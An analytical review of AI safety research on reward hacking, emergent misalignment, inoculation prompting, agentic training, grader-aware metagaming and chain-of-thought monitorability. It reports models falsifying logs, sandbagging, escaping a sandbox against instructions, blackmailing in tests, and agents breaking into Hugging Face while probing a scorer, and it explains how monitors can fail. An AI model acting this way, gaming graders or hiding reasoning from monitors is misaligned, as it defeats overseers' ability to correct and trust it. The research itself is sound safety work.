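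**Model character.** Claude may have a more consistent character than most open models, which would make what it learns in one context affect how it behaves in others. The AISI team notes that many open models have trouble identifying which model they are. But Llama became misaligned without any training in Claude's character. Anthropic also started from a pretrained model and applied safety training afterwards, although the coding transcripts from an earlier production run could have passed on some of Claude's tendencies. No study here compared the same model with and without character training.

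The tests may also have missed some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the usual questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. They call this conditional misalignment, because the bad behaviour appears only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. A reader of the MATS study suggested looking for the same pattern there. A simple way to do this would be to ask the standard questions in the format of the coding tasks.

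Null results could also be more common than published work suggests. One commenter says that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published. OpenAI found no emergent misalignment on two of Anthropic's evaluations in a model that often reasoned about its graders, though that model rarely hacked successfully.

The Olmo 3 family would allow a direct test of the role of reasoning training. The Think and Instruct versions share a base model, so if a researcher trained both in the same environments, with the same hints and no KL penalty, any difference in the results would have to come from their post-training. A researcher could test the role of hints by training Llama 3.3 70B in the MATS environments with and without a description of the hacks.

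### Inoculation outside Anthropic

The benefit of inoculation prompting transferred to one of the two open set-ups where researchers tested it. In Llama 3.3 70B, Jose and Stastny found that models trained with such a prompt still hacked but otherwise behaved about as well as models that had never learned to hack. The AISI team found no benefit in Olmo 7B, where the highest misalignment rates on Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption came from runs with inoculation prompts. But this was a weak test, because misalignment rates were low throughout, which left little to prevent, and the error bars were wide. The runs also used a KL penalty, which may already have reduced misalignment.

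An inoculation prompt has to be present throughout the training it is meant to make safe. Jose and Stastny asked whether a developer could instead inoculate a model in advance by training it on documents with the same message. They generated about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix loopholes. The model trained on them approved of hacking when asked directly and defended that view in debates.

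After reinforcement learning, the model with documents was more misaligned than the models without them, scoring 0.37–0.55 compared with 0.25–0.36. The documents had changed what the model said about hacking, but they had not broken the link between hacking and other bad behaviour, and may have strengthened that link. Similarly, in the crew-assignment experiments by Baines and colleagues, models kept endorsing a charter that they no longer followed.

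Documents could create an association that the model did not already have. Jose and Stastny also wrote documents that described reward hackers as consequentialists, people who judge actions by their consequences. Models trained on these documents gave more consequentialist answers after they learned to hack, while hacking alone had little effect on such answers. The failure therefore seems to come from trying to override an existing association, at least with about 200 million tokens of documents and LoRA training. Full training on a larger set might work better.

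Even a successful inoculation prompt may leave some misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for such answers. When they repeated that prompt in later tests, the model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written its own. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the training prompt fell from 18.4% in an ordinary run to 3.1% when the training examples included written reasoning.

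These experiments were supervised, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning that had both of the features that reduced the problem: the model learned from its own answers and reasoned before giving them. But Anthropic's evaluations did not include the inoculation prompt, so they could have missed misalignment that depends on it. A laboratory that uses inoculation prompting should also test the finished model with the training prompt and with variations on it, because in a related experiment, prompts that said the opposite of the original or shared only a few words with it sometimes brought the unwanted behaviour back.

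## Training in agentic environments: do measured propensities carry over?

A propensity is how often a model does something it is able to do. Many safety tests measure propensities by putting a model in one situation and counting its bad responses. These tests can miss tendencies in models trained to work for hours with tools, because those tendencies appear when the model gets stuck, tries again and guesses how someone will score its work. Short tests seem to predict fairly well which circumstances make a bad action more likely, but they are poor at predicting how often it will happen.

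### One round of agentic reinforcement learning

Suppose the task is to repair a program. The model gets the code, a terminal and an instruction to change files in one folder only. It reads and edits files, runs commands and checks the output, perhaps for 200 steps, until it reports that the job is finished. A grader then runs tests that the model has not seen and returns 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise.

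The model attempts the same task several times. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so under GRPO each passing attempt has an A of +1.73 and each failing one −0.58. The weights then move in the direction

A · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over the steps t,

where aₜ is what the model wrote at step t, hₜ is everything it had seen by then, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that makes aₜ more likely. Every step in an attempt gets the same A. Say one passing attempt succeeded on the twelfth repair, and the other succeeded because the model edited a file outside its folder. Training makes all the steps in both attempts more likely, including the forbidden edit, since the grader looked only at the tests.

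Agentic training rewards persistence especially strongly. If each repair independently has a 10% chance of working, a model that stops after one try gets the reward 10% of the time, and a model that tries up to 20 times gets it 88% of the time. Training also rewards working out what the grader checks, because code written for the likely tests passes more often. It rewards exceeding the permitted scope whenever a boundary keeps the model from the reward and crossing it carries no penalty. A developer can penalise such crossings, but the model then learns to avoid only the violations that the grader detects.

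A model without this training may never show these tendencies. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into a sandbox restriction, while a newer model trained for long tasks often kept trying. In one internal evaluation, the newer model was told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's rules told participants to submit publicly on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's rules and spent an hour finding a way around the sandbox, then posted its results on GitHub, whereas the earlier models gave up on the submission.

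That wording suggests the earlier models had also tried to publish. If so, they would have passed a test that counted successful submissions but failed one that counted attempts. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because the newer model was probably more capable as well. It had recently disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

### Reasoning about graders during o3's training

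The most detailed public record of such a tendency developing concerns OpenAI's o3. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported on checkpoints from capabilities-only reinforcement learning, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, the share of runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, so the model was not calling every evaluation an alignment test.

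A follow-up by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), studied metagaming, a broader habit of reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that wonders whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code is metagaming, even if it has no view on whether it is in training, evaluation or real use, and even if it guesses wrong about the tests. Metagaming rose on both alignment and capability evaluations.

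Longer reasoning does not explain the rise. On a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming increased steadily while its reasoning stayed about the same length. In another test, the model was told that it was being evaluated and that a score above a threshold would block its deployment. Several measures of awareness rose over training in this version, but not in one where a score *below* the threshold would block deployment. Both versions mentioned an evaluation, so the difference must come from the incentive to underperform.

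The model did not take on a malicious persona like that seen in emergent misalignment, but it still behaved badly. In one test, the model answers a survey in private and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers look power-seeking. The rate of misaligned actions started high and showed no clear net change, although the model reasoned more and more about oversight. One participant in the online discussion of the study suggests that the model convinces itself that the developers wanted the bad action, as if it were writing its own inoculation prompt. This is a guess, but it would explain why no malicious persona appeared.

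*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical reply, questions the published transcripts, singling out one in which the model answers a question from a dataset about situational awareness. The objection has some force for that transcript, because a model asked whether its developers are overseeing it can hardly avoid reasoning about oversight. It has less force against the rise on ordinary capability evaluations. A more serious limit for this section's question is that the results do not separate agent tasks from the rest of the reinforcement learning, so they cannot show that agentic training in particular was responsible.

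Later training changed the picture unevenly. The table compares the last checkpoint of the capabilities run with the o3 that OpenAI deployed.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, deployed o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Underperforming to avoid restrictions | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
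| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not reported | Not reported |

Of the two problems with reported rates, falsifying logs was by far the worse at the checkpoint, but underperforming was worse in the finished model. A researcher who used the checkpoint to predict the finished model's behavior would have been wrong about both rates and about which test it would do worse on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also cannot yet tell whether the model stopped metagaming about the logs or only stopped writing it down. Reasoning about reward also rose when OpenAI applied more capabilities training to models that had already had safety training, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, though OpenAI did not study this in depth.

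Metagaming was far rarer in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. The models differ, and an automatic filter chose which samples people checked, so they may have missed some cases. Even so, a test rate of 58% would be useless for predicting the rate in ordinary traffic. Metagaming can also be limited to a few variants of a single test. In one environment with about 100 variants, the model reasoned extensively about grading in only one, which asked for a realistic phishing email.

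### Acting on beliefs about the grader

A model can think about its grader and then ignore it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, therefore measured whether beliefs about the grader change what the model does. They took two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents with opposite contents. In one set, the grader rewards a certain style of code, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list), and OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are swapped. The score is

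grader gap = P(comprehension | grader prefers it, leadership doesn't) − P(comprehension | leadership prefers it, grader doesn't).

If the first copy writes comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that had merely picked up comprehensions from the documents would use them equally often in both copies, giving a gap of zero.

Over o3's capabilities run, the gap trended upward whenever the grader was one of the two parties. It stayed small when the documents set other parties against each other, such as the user and the leadership. In one honesty test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it needs the tool to finish the job. Here, too, the late checkpoint's choice to keep or break its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's choice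 did.

The measure also works on open models. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained versions of GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 to reward hack. The hacking version of GPT-OSS had an average gap of 86 points on list comprehensions, compared with 33 for the original. Kimi's gap grew far less, which fits Redwood's view that Kimi had learned hacking less thoroughly. So training that rewards the grader's approval pushed o3 and the two open models in the same direction. The sizes of the gaps are harder to compare across models, because they also depend on how well each model absorbed the documents. A research model without such training could easily have a small gap and still be a poor guide to a system that has had it.

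### Twenty models at the same decision

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models the same decisions. They started from 157 records of agents using tools, in which the danger comes from an ordinary request, not an attacker. They cut each record off at a critical point and asked the model for its next thought and action. They also created altered versions by changing one circumstance at a time. In one record, the user wants a computer shut down at midnight while it is running a video editor. In the altered version, the computer is running an intensive-care monitor. This produced 1,249 items.

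The main comparison is between when the agent can safely do what the user asked and when it can't and has to warn, ask, refuse or suggest something else. Among frontier models, 5.4–7.4% of actions were unsafe when a safe way existed and 26.8–40.0% when none did. For general open-weight models, the figures were 12.0–21.5% and 57.9–82.6%. All 20 models had a higher rate when there was no safe way, including the open models with extra safety training.

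The direction of the effect therefore carried over completely in this test, but the rates did not. At the midpoints of those ranges, the rise was 27 percentage points for the frontier group and 54 for the open group. The increases in odds were more similar, at about sevenfold and twelvefold respectively. Openness itself can't explain the difference, because Shang and colleagues count GLM-5.1, which has open weights, as a frontier model because of its capability. The groups also differ in size and training, and the experiment does not show which of these matters.

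In their tests, 45 of the 86 cases in which a model had acted safely became unsafe when nobody could review the action before it took effect. In one example, the models at first held back customers' personal data, but shared it once the user had approved the sharing in advance and gone offline. Making the action affect more people or systems turned 14 of 78 safe cases unsafe. An agent that behaves well in a test with a confirmation step may therefore behave quite differently when it runs unattended, as it usually does on long tasks.

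A panel of three AI models labelled the actions. A similar panel of five agreed with human safety labels on 79% of 84 checked items, so any one rate could plausibly be off by several percentage points. Such errors are unlikely to have produced the same direction in 20 models.

### Rates, rankings and a test that changes

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) measures how often models check safety evidence before deciding whether to act. In its benchmark, SAFE, a model decides whether to launch a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity. It can inspect safety evidence first, but sometimes loses points for doing so. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing. The four models tested, all closed, inspected the evidence at very different rates: 96% for Claude Opus 4.8, 72% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 68%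 for GPT-5.5 and 48% for o3.

These averages combine situations in which the rates differed widely. When the possible harm was negligible, o3 inspected in 15% of runs and Opus in 85%. When it was high, o3 inspected in 89% and Opus in nearly all. The gap between them shrank from 70 points to about 10, though o3's rate remained the lowest. All four models inspected more as the possible harm grew, and generally less as inspection became more expensive.

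The models mostly explained their choices in terms of expected value, but their behaviour fitted that explanation poorly. If a problem always causes a failed launch and the model cancels whenever it finds one, inspecting gains an average of 150p − c points, where p is the chance of a problem and c is the cost of inspecting. This is positive for two of the benchmark's four numerical costs (0, 10, 30 and 60) when p is 10%, and for all four when p is 70%. A model that maximised expected points would therefore inspect half the time at 10% and always at 70%. The inspection rates of GPT-5.5, o3 and Sonnet differed by only 13 to 21 percentage points between the two.

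Tafveez concludes that seeking evidence and acting cautiously on it are separate traits, because Opus inspected most often but cancelled least often after inspecting (53% of inspected cases, compared with 71% for o3 and 74% for Sonnet). These rates support the conclusion less well than they seem to, because Opus inspected almost everything. Only about half of its findings were therefore of medium or high severity, and it cancelled in every case that called for it. The other models skipped many of the harmless cases, so a larger share of their findings were serious. Ranking the models by caution would require comparing them on the same findings.

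*Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the blackmail study with the fictional company, has a worse version of this problem because o3 needed an adapted scenario. A low score on the original scenario could have reflected o3's confusion, and a score on the adapted one comes from a different test, so neither would show whether o3 is less inclined to blackmail than DeepSeek-R1. R1's blackmail rate of 79% comes from a scenario designed to make blackmail available and tempting. It shows that R1 will blackmail under such pressure, but it is very little evidence of how often R1 would do so in a real office.

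Model rankings hold up better than rates, but only among models that took the same test and understood it. SAFE included no open models, so it cannot show whether they would rank in the same order.

### From one decision to a long run

A small risk per step adds up over a long task. If each step independently had a 0.1% chance of a forbidden action, 39% of 500-step runs would contain at least one, yet a researcher running 1,000 single-turn tests would have a 37% chance of seeing none. The 39% depends on that independence, and the table gives two other patterns that would produce the same 0.1% in a single-turn test.

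| Pattern | Single-turn rate | 500-step runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| The same chance at every step of every task | 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% of tasks provoke it, with a 10% chance per step, and other tasks never do | 0.1% | 1% |
| The chance starts at 0.1% and doubles every 100 steps | 0.1% | 96% |

Real agents probably combine the last two patterns. They misbehave far more on some tasks than others, so misbehaviour clusters in a few runs. Within a run, each step depends on the earlier ones. A model that has failed ten times has those failures in its context, and may be more willing to try something forbidden than it was at the start. It may also forget its instructions. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions worse on long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer. This is encouraging because it suggests that part of the problem is a skill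 developers can teach.

A run can be unacceptable as a whole even when the per-step rate is zero. OpenAI describes a model that got past a security check through a sequence of actions, each of which could look harmless alone. In response, OpenAI added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it.

Harder tasks also produce fewer honest successes, so cheating can account for a larger share of successes even if the propensity to cheat stays the same. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes cheating among apparently successful runs on its longest tasks. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* puts the share at 16% of those successes, not of all attempts. If a model solved ten of 100 tasks honestly and passed two more by cheating, it would have cheated in 2% of its attempts but 17% of its successes.

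### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

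Many of the agents had been given tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they looked for a general way to get a passing score anyway. They assumed that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they tried to learn how it worked. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this search. METR judges that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI had not implemented the check that they were trying to defeat.

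In this case of metagaming, agents reasoned about a grader they couldn't see, got part of it wrong and acted on their belief. They also recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. The tendencies that o3's checkpoints showed in tests, and that we would expect from the arithmetic of agentic training, thus appeared together in a real system. It is less certain that such training caused them, because METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, which makes a connection more plausible.

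An agent's chance of joining the attack depended heavily on whether it had met the other agents. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 700 joined, which is at most 3.5% if there were at least 20,000. But among the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the message board they used to coordinate, more than 90% joined. The agents' decisions were also far from independent, since hundreds changed course after one agent shared a method that worked. A test of one isolated agent could not have measured either effect.

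METR had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that was itself involved. METR warns that these assistants made mistakes and often adopted the agents' view of events. The main sequence of events is probably right, but the detailed counts are less reliable.

There have been other incidents like this one. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly went against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception. METR began the list for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models. The list is good evidence that such behaviour occurs in strong systems, but it cannot be used to estimate a rate, because nobody knows how many runs there were without incident.

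### The case for short tests

Someone who works with short tests could fairly reply that a long run is a series of decisions and a short test examines one of them under controlled conditions. The results above support this view. Removing review or closing off the safe option made models less safe in a single next step, and nobody would expect those changes to make a long run safer. Small questions of coding style showed that o3's grader gap grew. If OpenAI's earlier models did set out to publish against their instructions, a short test of that first choice would have revealed the problem before any model was persistent enough to succeed.

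OpenAI also reports that it built evaluations from the failures of its long-running model, and that the model behaved more safely in actual use after OpenAI improved its results on them. These tests had an advantage over most tests on research models because OpenAI already knew which failures to look for.

The argument works best for predicting how a given model responds to a given circumstance. It works less well for predicting what further training will do, as the opposite movements in the two tests of o3 show. Intuition about how circumstances affect behavior can also be wrong. When Shang and colleagues disguised the risk in some of their items, frontier models acted more safely than on the originals, although one would expect the disguise to make the items harder. A short test also cannot detect a tendency that appears only after 100 failed attempts.

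A fairly cheap experiment could separate the effect of run length from the effect of training. A research group could put Olmo 3 32B through agentic reinforcement learning, save checkpoints, and give each one the same recorded runs, cut off at step 1, step 100 and step 500. If unsafe next actions became more common at the later cuts in every checkpoint, length alone would be enough to cause the increase. If this happened only in the later checkpoints, the training would be responsible, and researchers would need to be much more cautious about relying on tests of models without it.

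## Heavy reasoning training and the readability of chains of thought

OpenAI could count how often o3 reasoned about its graders only because the model wrote that reasoning down. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers or acts. Developers use it to catch misbehaviour that the answer alone would not reveal, so they need to know whether further training makes it more or less informative. In OpenAI's training runs and in small open models, reinforcement learning made the chain of thought more informative at first and then had little further effect. Researchers extrapolating from either trend would not have expected what OpenAI later reported about GPT-6 Astra.

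### Why reasoning training lengthens the text

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it outputs a token. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can attend to that result when it produces later tokens. A model that can't compute 47 × 86 in one go can write 47 × 80 = 3,760 and 47 × 6 = 282, then add the two to get 4,042.

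RLVR rewards the final answer, and longer reasoning often makes a correct answer more likely. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it succeeds in 60% of attempts (0.95¹⁰). If it also checks each step and catches half of its errors, it succeeds in 78%. Since GRPO reinforces whole attempts, the model learns to write more of these checks. A length penalty, such as the ones DeepSeek-AI uses for its reasoning modes, encourages shorter reasoning.

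This kind of training favours text that accompanies right answers, whether or not the text produced them. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding correct answers alone was not enough to make a model's reasoning checkable or to make its answers depend on that reasoning. On tasks where the trained models' reasoning scored low on both counts, training without written reasoning improved accuracy about as much as training with it.

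### Monitorability and faithfulness

The main study of how training affects monitorability is *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI's summary of it, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. The monitor here is another language model, and the property may be harmful, such as deception, or harmless, such as reliance on a hint. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, since a better monitor can infer more from the same text.

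A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the actual cause of the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, use long multiplication to explain how faithfulness differs from usefulness to a monitor. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may leave out that step, so its text is not completely faithful to its computation, but a monitor that also knows the fact can still follow the reasoning. Text can also be faithful but useless to a monitor if it records the real cause in a form the monitor can't understand.

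A monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought even when the text plays no part in causing that behaviour. If a model tends to write a certain phrase before it cheats, a monitor can use the phrase as a warning, although later training could remove this correlation. A study that finds unfaithful reasoning therefore doesn't establish how much a monitor would miss.

### From prompted to trained reasoning

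Early doubts about chains of thought came from studies of models that reasoned because a prompt asked them to "think step by step". These studies found that the written reasoning often did not reflect the computation behind the answer. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites this line of work, including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023).

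There are good reasons to expect a different result after heavy reasoning training. OpenAI argues that a prompted chat model writes its reasoning under the same rules as the rest of its reply, so the reasoning also has to sound helpful and harmless. It also argues that reinforcement learning that scores only the answer teaches the model to treat its reasoning as a private workspace, and favours reasoning that helps it reach the answer. In an OpenAI experiment that fits this account, researchers asked reasoning models follow-up questions about what they had done, such as whether they had used a hint. Monitors improved more when they could read the new chains of thought than when they saw only the new answers.

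Hard problems may also force useful reasoning into the text, since a model that can't solve a problem silently has to write out some of the steps. But when Xiong and colleagues tested small models, monitorability was lower on harder problems. It fell as logic puzzles grew larger, and it was lower on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, than on easier science questions from MMLU. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a model may rely on a hint in the prompt without saying so when it can't solve the problem itself.

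These two ideas are compatible if text is most revealing on problems that a model can solve in writing but not silently. The set of such problems would change as models improve. A frontier system may need little or no writing to solve a problem that a model with 4 billion parameters has to work through in writing, so the small model's results on that problem would overstate how much the frontier system's text reveals.

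Optimisation can also change the reasoning text directly. If the grader reads the reasoning, training favours reasoning that the grader scores highly. Even if the grader sees only the answer, training changes how the model reasons, because the update also covers the reasoning tokens. OpenAI lists three ways this could reduce monitorability: length limits encourage models to reason less, models may avoid reasoning that tends to lead to low rewards, and noise in training may make the text drift. The KL penalty that made Olmo's reasoning about its hacks less honest is another indirect pressure.

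### How OpenAI measured it

The OpenAI suite has 13 evaluations, with 24 environments between them, of three types.

| Type | What the researchers set up | What the monitor has to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | They change one thing in the model's input, such as adding a hint | That this change affected the answer |
| Process | They choose problems with few valid solutions, which experts have listed | Which steps the model took |
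| Outcome-property | They choose tasks where they can measure a property of the output, such as reward hacking | Whether the output has the property |

The score, called g-mean², is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases flagged) × (share of other cases not flagged).

A monitor that catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25. A score of 0.29 could mean that the monitor is little better than chance, or that it catches 30% of true cases with almost no false alarms.

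Intervention tests need an adjustment because the model might have given the hinted answer anyway. If the hint raises the share of runs that answer B from 20% to 80%, it must have caused at least 60 of those 80 points, or 75% of the B answers. The metric takes this minimum into account in setting how many B answers the monitor should flag.

### Reasoning length, reinforcement learning and size

OpenAI found most of the frontier reasoning models it tested fairly monitorable. Monitoring the chain of thought worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting. The comparison included two open models, Kimi K2 Thinking and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. However, monitorability was very low on Scruples, a test of whether monitors can detect reasoning about flattering the user.

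Longer reasoning made models easier to monitor. The researchers could vary the reasoning effort of a single model, so differences in weights do not explain the result. The score also does not rise just because a longer text gives the monitor more to flag, since g-mean² penalises false alarms. Length is a poor guide to monitorability across different models, though. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) applied the released tests to a version of Google's open Gemma that generates text in blocks, and found it about as monitorable as ordinary Gemma even though it wrote less reasoning on every test.

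OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two frontier reinforcement-learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale used at the time did not materially degrade monitorability, but warned that two runs could not rule out degradation in much larger ones.

A test of whether a monitor could detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance, had seemed to show a late decline, but Guan and colleagues later traced the decline to noise. The researchers had sampled each problem 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without, and kept every problem on which the intervention appeared to have an effect. If the intervention has no effect and the model gives the target answer 20% of the time either way, the measured difference has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and nearly half of such problems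 show a positive effect by chance. The monitor's score then drops because it is marked wrong for not detecting an effect on those problems, even though there was none.

The correction uses 60% of the samples to decide whether to include a problem and the rest to score it. From about step 600 of the run, too few problems qualified to give a reliable score. The correction removes the evidence that monitorability declined on this test, but it does not show that monitorability stayed high.

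To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining computation spanned a hundredfold range, then gave each one reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. Larger models do more computation per token, so they can do more reasoning that doesn't appear in the chain of thought. In general, a large model at low reasoning effort was harder to monitor than a smaller model that reached similar ability by reasoning for longer. Choosing the smaller model takes more computation and sometimes slightly reduces ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

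The researchers trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. Even so, this experiment gave more reason for concern about future systems than the two reinforcement-learning runs did, because it compared models of similar ability.

### The same trend in small open models

Xiong and colleagues trained two models that already wrote long chains of thought: Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They used GRPO for 800 steps and rewarded only correct answers and proper formatting. They also used g-mean². For this, they added hints to questions in mathematics, code, science and general knowledge, and used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as the monitor.

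The table shows the change in g-mean², averaged over the two models and three of the test areas. The first column gives the change from the starting model to the best checkpoint up to step 300. The second gives the further change from that checkpoint.

| Training data | Steps 0–300 | Steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four subjects | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
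| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

This agrees with OpenAI's result in direction and timing, despite a very large difference in scale. The contrast between the columns is probably exaggerated, because picking the best early checkpoint favors lucky scores, and the later steps are then compared against them. But the training curves also show a quick rise followed by a plateau or slight decline in most tests.

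The gain depended heavily on the training data. Training Qwen3-4B on science even reduced monitorability on code and sandbagging tests, although the sandbagging result could be affected by the kind of noise that misled OpenAI. Training on instruction following improved monitorability most consistently. When the researchers trained the models on the other subjects for 600 steps and then on instruction following for another 600, peak scores reached 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the smaller model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 without the second stage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) also reports that post-training aimed at making reasoning informative helped monitors predict safety behaviour on three benchmarks. More training therefore does not always reduce monitorability.

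The two studies seem to disagree about length. When Xiong and colleagues raised the distilled model's maximum response length during mathematics training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, its average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. Both results can be right, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model reasoned, while this experiment varied how much the model could write during training. The open-model result does count against OpenAI's suggestion that length limits in training make reasoning less monitorable, at least for one small model and one dataset.

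Xiong and colleagues can't confirm the effect of size. Qwen3-4B had higher peak scores than the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but the smaller model had learned its reasoning style from a teacher model, so size may not explain the difference. Ability and monitorability had no consistent relationship across checkpoints, and some gains in ability came with lower monitorability.

Part of the early gain may come from closer attention to the prompt rather than more honest reasoning. Monitorability rose as the reasoning and the answer attended more to the prompt, and tended to fall as the answer attended more to the reasoning. Since the hints are in the prompt, a model that attends more to it could mention them more often without relying more on its written reasoning. To test whether the answer depended on the reasoning, the researchers changed the conclusion at the end of the reasoning and measured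 whether the answer changed with it. This measure closely tracked g-mean² in Qwen3-4B, which makes the score more credible for that model, but tracked it less consistently in the distilled model.

### Could an outside researcher have foreseen the change?

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. This finding was based largely on adversarial tests.

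Later that month the company published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. In April, Guan and colleagues had described the company's aim as avoiding strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. Hiding the reasoning from graders removes a model's most direct reason to write reasoning that they would score highly, but the indirect pressures remain, along with any effects of pretraining and architecture.

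Those other effects may be large. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied two indirect measures of monitorability: how well models reason without writing anything, and how far they can control the contents of their chains of thought. Better pretraining and some changes in architecture improved unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

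The pretraining result suggests that the progress that made chains of thought useful could later make them less necessary. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. On OpenAI's main dataset, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-4's skill at using written reasoning was enough to motivate the training of reasoning models. Log perplexity has since fallen below 0.8, and the lower it gets, the more a model can probably work out without writing its reasoning down.

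A researcher who trained one open model with RLVR would have seen a curve that rises and levels off, and could not have predicted the change from it. Someone who compared open models of several sizes, with and without written reasoning, would have had a better chance of predicting the direction. Open weights make this comparison easier because the researcher can read the whole chain of thought and can also prevent the model from writing one. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) cites MonitorBench, a benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. That result compares different models, so it can hold even though Xiong and colleagues found no steady relationship within a training run.

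Architecture would have been harder to anticipate. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass each token through the same layers several times and so can do more reasoning before writing anything. Wang and colleagues treat this design as speculation. They found that small open looped models were not systematically less monitorable than comparable ordinary ones, although adding loops reduced monitorability on some tasks under stress tests. Even an outsider who had guessed the design correctly would have had only mixed evidence about how it would affect monitorability. The safety experts Fortune describes were more alarmed by the prospect of other companies taking the technique further than by Astra's own readability.

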